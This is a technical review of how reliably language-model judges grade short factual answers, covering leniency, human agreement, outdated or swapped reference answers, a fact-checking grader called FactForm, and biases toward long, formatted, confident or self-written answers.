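Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c as the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the gap between two models. P₊ can then be calculated from the acceptance rate for wrong answers. The estimates of P₊ were 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B, 0.82 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers conclude that judges tend to accept answers when in doubt.

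A lenient judge in this sense doesn't always give scores that are too high. If the true score is s, the model implies that

judge's score − s = (1 − P_c)(P₊ − s)

The judge overrates a model only if P₊ is greater than the model's true score, s, since a very good model gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. With P_c at 0.66 and P₊ at 0.99, Llama 2 70B should score a model with a true score of 56.0 at about 70.6. It actually gave the 7B chat model 67.5, which is reasonably close.

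The formula works less well for other judges. It predicts that GPT-4 Turbo will slightly overrate models with true scores below 69, but GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine models lower than humans did, including three in that range. The estimated P₊ for JudgeLM, a 7B model trained for grading, is only 0.19, which would imply scores well below the human ones, but JudgeLM overrated eight of the nine models. The Llama judges' scores were nearly always too high, which is strong evidence that they are lenient, but P₊ is not a dependable measure of leniency.

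### Wrong names and missing detail

Agreement also varies widely by type of wrong answer, which the average does not show. Thakur and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from one small model by type and counted how many of each type the two judges caught. Their example question asks for the five monarchs of the House of Tudor, excluding Lady Jane Grey. The reference answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I".

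| Type of wrong answer | Example | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many names | James I added to the five | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few names | Only four names | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without numbers | 33.9% | 23.3% |

The judges almost always rejected answers with a wrong name, but they accepted between two thirds and three quarters of the answers that lacked detail. Some readers may agree with accepting such answers, since "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" is a natural way to name the last three Tudors. The human graders rejected that answer because they were instructed to mark under-specified answers wrong. The basic judge prompt printed in the paper doesn't include this rule, so part of the disagreement may come from different instructions.

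The researchers tried four prompts, from 45 to 301 tokens long. With detailed guidelines in the prompt, the three best judges agreed with humans slightly more often, while the weaker judges agreed less often, perhaps because they could not follow so many instructions at once.

Simpler tests revealed basic failures in the weaker judges. Some rejected answers copied word for word from the references. Others, notably Llama 2 70B, accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to many questions that called for a name or a date. Llama 2 7B could change its verdict on "Granite City", a nickname for Aberdeen, when the researchers shuffled the references, although the answer was always among them.

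### Newer judges

A 2026 validation gives a better idea of current judges. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran wrote 9,045 questions that each need a list of three to ten items, such as the Academy Awards that one film won. They found that a judge agrees poorly with people when it compares two whole lists, so they first paired each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then graded each pair separately.

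To check the judge, human graders applied the criteria in its prompt to 3,313 items from three models' answers. The judge agreed with them on 92.8% of the items, with a κ of 0.79. A rule that accepted an item if its word overlap with the reference was at least 0.5 agreed with them on 89.3%, with a κ of 0.74. For short items like names and dates, the judge therefore agreed with human graders only slightly more than the word-overlap rule did.

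The 92.8% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because rejecting every item would have given roughly 75%. Going by the precision that humans measured for each model, only about a quarter of the items were right.

This judge was slightly stricter than the human graders. The table gives the average score of each model's lists. The score combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of reference items that the model found.

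| Model | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.164 | 0.150 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The judge ranks the three models in the same order as the human graders do, but its scores are between one and three points too low. Thakur and colleagues' Llama judges mostly erred by being too lenient. This benchmark shows that a judge with a reference answer isn't always lenient, though one benchmark can't show that judges in general have become strict.

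Small judges have probably improved the most. In 2024, Llama 3 8B scored one model 17 points above the human figure. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran later used Qwen 3.5 4B to regrade one model's answers to all 9,045 questions, and it gave an average score of 0.354. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.346. The two judges' scores for individual lists differed by 0.022 on average. The researchers compared the small judge with the large one but not with people, so any mistakes that both judges make would not appear in these figures.

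Newer judges also give nearly the same scores when they grade the same answers again. GPT-OSS-120B graded three models' answers five times with some randomness in its output, and no model's average score changed by more than about 0.002. Between 86% and 90% of the lists received the same score all five times.

In other recent checks, agreement ranges from 97.5% for Nemotron (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues) to 83.6% for GPT-4o when limited to single-digit replies (Balamurali and Cheng). These figures overlap with those from 2023, when the GPT-3.5 judge in EVOUNA reached 93.6% on short answers. Much of the variation must therefore come from the answers and the labels.

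### Why the figures vary so much

One source of variation is how well people agree with each other.

| Study | What people checked | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Facts, with a search engine | κ 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions | Match with the reference | κ 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues, TriviaQA | Match with the reference | κ 0.97 to 1.00 |
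| Thakur and colleagues, TriviaQA | Match with the reference | π 0.96 |

The questions in the first two rows come from the same source, but people agreed less when they looked up the facts than when they compared two short texts, which is easier and involves fewer judgement calls. Wang and colleagues had also removed about a sixth of the questions, including those whose answers change over time, which were among the questions the fact-checkers disagreed on.

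People can disagree about an answer even after finding the same facts. In an example from Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT was asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975 and answered "Jack Nicholson". The researchers count this as false because Nicholson received the award in 1976, but another grader might have accepted it because the award was for a film released in 1975.

Human disagreement limits how well any grader can score. Suppose that every answer has a true verdict and that each person gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other. Two people then agree on a share

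1 − 2e(1 − e)

of the answers. The two fact-checkers agreed on 86.4%, which gives an e of about 7%. A perfect grader would therefore agree with either of them on only about 93% of answers. On EVOUNA's Natural Questions answers, where two people agreed on about 96%, it would agree with one person on about 98%. Kamalloo and colleagues reduced the problem by having a third person settle disagreements. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran don't report how often two people agreed, so nobody can tell how many of the 7.2% of items in dispute were the judge's mistakes.

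Agreement also depends on the type of answer. TriviaQA mostly asks for names, and its references list many aliases, so containment accepted about 90% of the correct answers from EVOUNA's four chat systems. On Natural Questions, where more answers are descriptions, it accepted between 76% and 80%. The GPT-3.5 judge also did better on TriviaQA for all five systems. Lists are harder to grade because the grader has to decide how many items are enough, so list-style questions were a common source of error even for GPT-4 in the 2023 study. Grading each item separately avoids that decision.

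The last source of variation is how specific an answer has to be. Of 1,490 answers, Kamalloo and colleagues accepted about 74 that differed from the reference in level of detail, while Thakur and colleagues told their graders to reject under-specified answers. Some of the 74 were more specific than the reference and would pass under either rule. If the rest were all marked wrong, the human labels would change on up to 5% of the answers, enough for a judge that looks accurate in one study to look lenient in the other.

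## Whether the reference answer or the facts should decide

One question in EVOUNA asks for the largest city in Ohio. The references name Cleveland, which used to be the largest, and a model answered "Columbus", which is the largest now. A grader has to reject this answer if it follows the references and accept it if it checks the facts.

*Judging Against the Reference* argues that if a benchmark counts an answer as correct when it agrees with the reference, the judge should apply that rule even when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. It leaves mistakes in the references for the benchmark's maintainers to fix. Feng and colleagues think the grader should trust a match with the reference but look up the facts when there is no match, because reference lists are often incomplete or out of date.

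### Experiments in which the reference must win

Some experiments use false answers on purpose. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) and *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) both study what a model does when its prompt contradicts what it learned in training. The grader has to report whether the reply matches the prompt's answer or the one learned in training, and a grader that corrected false answers would ruin the experiment.

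*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* uses containment. A program searches the first 256 tokens of the reply for both answers and records whether it finds one, the other, both or neither. On 100 replies from one dataset, the shares were 57%, 9%, 34% and 0%, in that order, and a model judge's were 59%, 10%, 30% and 1%. String matching doesn't draw on outside knowledge, so it can't override the reference. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* instead uses Llama 3 8B as a judge, to allow for paraphrases.

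The same issue comes up without deliberate falsehood when a benchmark updates its references, because a judge trained before the update may have learned the old answer.

### What judges do with a swapped reference

*Judging Against the Reference* tests whether judges follow a reference that they have reason to think is false. The researchers took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-open, PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA (questions sorted by how quickly their answers change). For each question, they replaced the reference with a different answer and had GPT-4o write two candidate sentences, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the replacement. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four cases, shown here for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

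| Reference shown to the judge | Candidate's answer | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan (original) | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Bing Russell | correct |

In a random swap, the new reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so one person's name replaces another's. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a wrong answer that someone might give. Thirteen judges then graded the candidates with the SimpleQA prompt.

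The task is easy if the judge only compares the two texts. A judge that rejected everything would score 50% with either reference. A judge that ignored the reference and graded by the true answer would score 100% with the original reference and 0% with the swapped one. The table gives results for random swaps on SciQ, in percent, and its last two columns cover only the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | Non-matching answers rejected |
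|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

(The last two columns should average to the swapped accuracy. For the larger reasoning model they give 84.5, a small inconsistency in the published figures.)

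When the reference is false, GPT-4o rejects nearly every answer, including 86% of those that match the reference. The small reasoning model accepts almost every match, but it also accepts three quarters of the true answers that contradict the reference. Llama 3.3 70B makes both mistakes often enough to do worse than a judge that rejects everything.

Losses were smaller on the other datasets. GPT-4o lost 27 points on PopQA and 37 on NQ-open, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 14 and 33. The researchers suggest that PopQA is easier because most of its questions are "who" questions, where a different name still makes sense as an answer.

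### Whether the judge's own knowledge is the cause

The researchers tested whether the judges were just bad at following instructions when a reference looked odd. They asked each judge the questions directly, kept those on which its answer differed from the original reference, and used its answer as the swapped reference. For example, the original reference for a word meaning the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". On NQ-open, accuracy with these swapped references was almost the same as with the originals. The judges can therefore follow changed references that match their own answers.

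This control is not entirely clean. In these cases the original reference conflicts with the judge's answer, so a judge that always followed its own answer should have done worse with the original, and the gap should have reversed. Instead, the gap only vanished. A likely reason is that the control selects questions the judge got wrong, where its training probably gave only weak support for its answer. The effect seems to depend on how firmly the judge's training supports an answer different from the reference.

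Other results fit this reading. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They lost less on questions whose answers change quickly. Badshah and Sajjad noticed that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately once they saw the reference.

### Size, reasoning and prompts

The researchers conclude that the weakness persists as models get bigger and reflects a fundamental limitation of current judges. They have good evidence that it persists with size in models that answer without reasoning first. On SciQ, random swaps lowered Qwen 2.5's score by 42 points at 7 billion parameters, 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion.

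The reasoning models don't fit the conclusion. Reasoning cut the loss from 49 points to 14 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3, but only from 44 to 40 for the 4-billion-parameter version, so size does seem to matter once a model has been trained to reason. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which shows that a judge can follow a false reference almost perfectly. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so its result can't show that scale is the remedy.

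Prompting a model to reason does not have the same effect as training it to reason. When GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning, its loss on SciQ rose from 49 points to 66 for random swaps, though it fell from 22 to 18 for plausible ones. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was wrong and that the enemy should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer that matched the reference incorrect. An instruction to use only the reference cut the loss for random swaps to 34 points, which is still large.

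Random swaps also exaggerate the practical danger, since a benchmark is unlikely to contain an error like listing Bing Russell as the tiger. Plausible swaps on FreshQA are closer to an updated reference, and 11 of the 13 judges lost two points or less on them. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 and GPT-4o lost 8.4. Researchers who use a recent judge to grade ordinary updated answers need not worry much about this problem, but those who grade counterfactual answers should first swap a few dozen references and check whether the verdicts change with them.

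### How quickly references go out of date

A judge that always follows the reference answer will grade incorrectly when the reference is wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular benchmarks for questions whose answers change over time, and searched Wikipedia and the web for current answers. For a question about the most populous country, the reference, from 2023, is China, but by 2025 the answer was India. As of July 2025, the share of time-sensitive questions with outdated references ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

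These percentages don't apply to whole benchmarks, because most questions have stable answers. People who checked a sample also found that only about 90% of the retrieved answers reflected the evidence, so search errors could account for a good part of the lowest figure.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference was outdated. This happened on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o mini and on 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2 7B. They conclude that newer models are affected more, but the rates for Llama 3.2 3B, among the newest models they tested, were only 9% to 11%. GPT-4o mini's rate on Natural Questions was 24.1%, and only 24.2% of the references there were outdated, so it apparently gave the current answer in nearly every case where the reference was outdated. That is hard to believe of a small model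 answering from memory. The rate is probably inflated because the researchers also used GPT-4o mini to extract the "current" answers from the search results, so its errors would have counted as correct. This makes the comparison between models unreliable, though the finding that references become outdated still holds.

### Nine graders judged by the facts

Reference answers can be incomplete as well as out of date, and testing graders against the facts catches both problems. Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, each to a different question. EVOUNA's labels, which are based on reference answers, mark about half of them incorrect. Nine graders scored all 998 before anyone checked the facts. Two annotators then labelled 400 of the answers, seeing only the question and the answer and looking up the facts themselves. A third person settled 44 disagreements. In the final labels, 272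 answers were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 either gave no real answer or were ones nobody could decide.

The 400 answers included every one that the researchers' own grader, FactForm, graded differently from at least one of three model judges, and a random sample of the rest. The researchers weighted the results so that the disputed answers would not count too heavily. The annotators also agreed less on the disputed answers, with a κ of 0.50, compared with 0.85 on the random sample.

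In this study, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA turned out to be right, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. At these rates, a system that scored 60% by the references would actually be right about 69% of the time.

The next table compares the graders' scores with the fact-based labels. For graders that give partial credit, false acceptance is the average score of wrong answers, and false rejection is the average credit withheld from correct ones. Balanced error is the mean of the two. The ranking column gives the chance that a correct answer scores above a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

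| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
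| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

All three judges used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, with only the references as evidence. Correct answers still received 16% to 20% less credit than they deserved. Containment did better than both trained equivalence models, which accepted far too many wrong answers.

FactForm's advantage comes entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. It gave wrong answers nearly three times as much credit as the correct-or-incorrect judge did. FactForm's balanced error was 0.156 on answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, about half that of the judges, but 0.244 on answers that EVOUNA marks correct, where the correct-or-incorrect judge's was 0.192. If the references are complete and current, checking answers against the facts as well as the references can make grading worse.

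### How FactForm grades an answer

FactForm first collects evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence the evidence. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and a program keeps about 4,000 characters of the most relevant passages. A second model call condenses these passages into a short factual note or indicates that they don't settle the question. FactForm uses the same note for every answer to that question.

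The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form:

1. Does the answer commit to one candidate, offer several, or give none?
2. How does it relate to the references? It may be equivalent, more specific, less specific, partial (some of several requested items) or different.
3. If it doesn't match a reference, does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open?
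4. If it is different and the note leaves the matter open, is it correct as far as the judge knows?
5. Does it state anything false about the very thing the question asks?

The judge also estimates h, the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. A program turns the form into a score.

| Outcome on the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
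| Equivalent to a reference, or more specific | 1 |
| No match, and the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific, and the note leaves it open | 0.85 |
| Partial, and the note leaves it open | 0.6 |
| Different, and the note leaves it open | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, if the judge considers it correct, is unsure or considers it incorrect |

A false statement at step 5 multiplies this score by 0.25. If B is the result, the final score is

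s = 0.9B + 0.1h

For the Ohio question, "Columbus" gives a single candidate that differs from "Cleveland", so the judge checks the note. The note supports Columbus and the answer contains no false statement, so B is 1. Because h is close to 1, the final score rounds to 1.00. The judge that saw only the references scored the same answer 0. If the search had found nothing useful, FactForm would have relied on the judge's own knowledge, and a verdict of "correct" would have given a B of 0.75 and a final score of about 0.77.

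Notes can also cause grading errors. A system was asked which number on the Beaufort scale is a gale and answered 9, but the reference was 8. A loosely worded note described gales as covering forces 8 and 9, so FactForm scored the answer 0.98. Of the answers that FactForm accepted because of a note, 81% were correct, compared with 98% of those it matched to a reference.

Without the note of retrieved facts, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, so the note accounts for only about 0.010 of its 0.035 lead over the best judge. Much of the rest probably comes from step 4, in which the judge uses its own knowledge to grade answers that differ from every reference. Using such knowledge led GPT-4o to reject matching answers in the swapped-reference tests. FactForm avoids that problem by accepting answers that match a reference without drawing on the judge's own knowledge.

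The result may not carry over to other judge models. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 and the reference-based judges had 0.050 to 0.051 on the 285 labelled answers that all of them scored. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. FactForm still ranked answers best, but it costs about four times as much per answer as a reference-based judge.

### Answers that are right but less specific

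The facts don't settle every disagreement about an answer, because more than one answer can be true. One question asks where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. The reference is "Barbican Centre", but "London" and "UK" are also true. Yona and colleagues' scheme counts all three as accurate but gives the coarser answers a lower score for informativeness. With the decay rate λ set to 0.5, "Barbican Centre" scores 1, "London" 0.61 and "UK" 0.37.

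To build such lists, the researchers took short descriptions of people, places and things from the database Wikidata and had the language model PaLM 2 write coarser versions of each reference. This produced 12,452 questions with about three answers each. In a hand check of 124 questions, every added answer was true, but some were useless. For a question about which music label represents a singer, the list included "a music label".

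Accepting the coarser answers raised accuracy by only about five points when models answered in the usual way, because they seldom give coarse answers. Asked three times when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different full dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958. The researchers therefore sampled several answers and had a model state what they had in common, which here is "1958". With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

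Accuracy under the multi-level lists also stayed fairly steady for obscure subjects, while accuracy under the original references dropped steeply. The models seem to have learned something about these subjects, but not the details. But coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could name Russia as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name and be marked correct without having learned anything about that person.

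Model judges without an explicit rule for such answers can be stricter than human raters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two researchers rated GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and the relevant laws. The model judge rejected an answer they accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one they rejected in 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. Those rejections would have been correct under Thakur and colleagues' rule against under-specified answers.

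### Questions with several right answers

For some questions the reference list is bound to be incomplete. In *QAMPARI*, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) wrote questions with at least five answers each and 13 on average, such as which players the Brooklyn Nets have drafted. They score a model's whole list by precision, recall and F1, counting list items instead of words.

Suppose a model names ten players. Six are on a reference list of eight, two are correct but missing from it, and two are wrong. Precision is 6/10, recall is 6/8, and F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 0.67. Adding the two missing players to the reference list would raise all three figures to 0.80.

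Amouyal and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete answer lists on 200 questions. One of them spent up to 12 minutes per question looking for further correct answers and added a median of two. The precision of four systems rose by five to six points. Recall rose for two systems and fell for the other two, since a longer list contains more answers for a system to miss. The ranking of the systems did not change, so an incomplete list may be good enough for comparing similar systems, even though it understates how well all of them do. But the additions were incomplete too, and a system that found unusual answers could lose more points than the rest.

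*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving a judge a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In one test, a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage arose because the correct answers in that test repeated it. When the task was to find errors in summaries, a reference summary led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though under one of the two scoring methods the increase could have been due to chance.

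Instructions written for each type of question can prevent some of these errors. Goloburda and colleagues used separate judge prompts for three types of question, and the judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers. Because the annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, this agreement shows that the judge applied the rules as intended but doesn't establish that the accepted answers were true.

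### Choosing a standard

The reference should decide when the researcher has chosen the answer deliberately, as in counterfactual experiments, freshly updated datasets and questions about a given passage. Jiang and colleagues object that BoolQ's passages hold models to outdated answers. When given the passage, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the old references more often than with current facts, by 12 percentage points. But if the test is meant to measure reading comprehension, the model should follow the passage even when it is old.

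When a score is used to measure a model's factual knowledge, graders should judge answers by the facts. Columbus is the largest city in Ohio, so a model that gives that answer should get credit even if an outdated reference names another city. Graders only need to check answers that don't match a reference, as in the cascade that tries exact match first.

Much of this checking can happen before grading. FactForm's notes come from the question alone, so a benchmark's maintainers could review them once and store them as additional references. Every grader would then use the same evidence, and a judge would need to rely less on its own knowledge. Maintainers would still have to update the notes, and questions about changing facts should include a date. For example, the answer to "Which country had the largest population in 2025?" won't change, and the grader doesn't have to guess which year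 the model's answer refers to.

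## Whether model judges favour fluent, long or self-similar answers

Critics of model judges say that they reward long answers, fluent or confident wording, and answers resembling their own, none of which affects whether a short factual answer is right. Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two answers without a reference answer and picks the better one. If the two are about equally good, even a slight preference for longer text will decide the result. Answer matching leaves less room for such preferences, because the judge only has to say whether one answer agrees with the reference.

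### Length

Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that an unbiased judge would call a tie. The paper, *Judging the Judges*, has the same main title as a different paper by Thakur and colleagues. In 50 of the pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In other pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings and bullet points. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter or plain one.

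| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The Llama and Gemini judges clearly preferred longer answers. Claude leaned towards shorter ones, but its score of −0.12 over 50 pairs is a margin of only six pairs, and choosing the shorter of two equivalent answers is arguably good judgement. In 25 further pairs, where one answer was cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

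In real answers, length and content are hard to separate. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from US physicians. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, but longer medical answers may well be more complete. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of long answers to the extra information in them. However, Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long clinical answers kept their high scores even after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

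Stronger judges show less bias toward padded answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs where the worse answer is superficially appealing. Its measure of bias toward the padded answer was 0.547 for Qwen 3 1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax.

Reasoning before the verdict also helps. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair and measured how consistent the verdicts of Qwen 3 4B remained. Consistency was 73.9% when the judge answered directly and 83.5% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also raised consistency, from 83.4% to 91.3%, when the researchers only swapped the order of the two answers. It therefore seems to make this judge more consistent in general, with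 no special effect on its bias towards longer answers.

None of these judges had a reference answer. Among the 2023 judges that did, one rejected many correct long answers and another accepted many wrong long ones, so length made them less accurate but not consistently more lenient.

### Fluent and confident wording

Model judges' clearest preference in presentation is for markdown. Two people who looked at 30 of Soumik's formatted pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This preference matters for grading essays and advice, but it can hardly affect a grader that receives only a short answer such as "August 4, 1961".

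Tone can affect how judges grade short answers, though. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with judges that could see the reference answer. The researchers had GPT-4o add either confident phrases, such as "I am confident that", or hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", to 2,000 answers from EVOUNA. People checked that the new wording was natural. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

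| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

No judge accepted more of the correct answers when they were worded confidently, and GPT-4o rejected wrong answers about as often when they sounded sure (83.3%) as when they were plain (82.1%). Hedging lowered scores with some judges. In this sample 84.4% of GPT-4's answers were correct, and GPT-4o's error rates as a judge imply a score of about 81% for the plain versions and 64% for the hedged ones, although both gave the same facts.

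Hedging barely affected the human graders, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the hedged one. GPT-4 Turbo didn't penalise hedged answers either, so model judges don't inherently have this fault. Some hedged answers are also close to refusals. One says that it cannot give a definitive answer and then names a person, and without a rule for such cases, it may be unclear how a judge should grade it.

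In the same study's pairwise comparisons, made without reference answers, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that figure fell to 22.8%.

These experiments change how sure an answer sounds but not how well it is written. To find out whether a judge that sees the reference answer is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is well written, researchers would have to give the judge the same wrong answer twice, once in a few plain words and once in elegant prose.

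### The original evidence for self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles, then compare their own summaries with those of other models and of people, without a reference summary. If two models judged by the same standard, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to Llama's 70% of the time, Llama would prefer its own 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the sum was above 100%, so at least one of the two favoured its own summaries.

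The models' judgements were inconsistent. Reversing the order of two summaries changed GPT-4's answer 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Self-preference was weaker when the models rated one summary at a time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of it, but Llama 2 gave similar ratings to summaries from every source.

Panickssery and colleagues suspect that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 told its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion. The researchers accept that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

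Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that judges favour familiar text. They measure familiarity by perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is

exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it))

where p is the probability that the judge model assigns to each token. Low perplexity means that the text holds few surprises for the model. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity, because the model built it out of words it considered likely. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

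If judges favour their own answers because the writing is familiar, they should also favour answers from related models, which write in similar ways. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this family preference by having judges score only other models' answers, then checks how much of it the judge's token probabilities explain.

### Separating bias from quality

A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, try to subtract this legitimate part. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b the judge's bias toward its own. They assume that the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). Their DBG score is the average difference between the two:

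DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Nobody can observe δ, so the researchers used three outside models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) in place of the unbiased judge. The score is the judge's win rate according to its own verdicts minus its win rate according to the three models' verdicts.

For example, Qwen 2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, even though it preferred them in 52.3% of comparisons. The outside judges preferred them in 54.5%, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points. Llama preferred its own answers in half of the same comparisons, but the outside judges preferred them in only 45.5%, so its score is +4.5 points.

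The outside judges are an imperfect standard. In a check of 100 comparisons, they gave one model 66% of the wins, close to the 63% people gave it, but they agreed with people on only 74% of the individual verdicts.

A more serious problem is that the DBG score can make a weak judge look biased when it is choosing at random. The score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a very small model may be choosing almost at random, and a judge that did so would give its own answers about half of the wins. If the outside judges gave those answers 5% of the wins, the random judge would have a DBG score of about 45 points without favouring itself.

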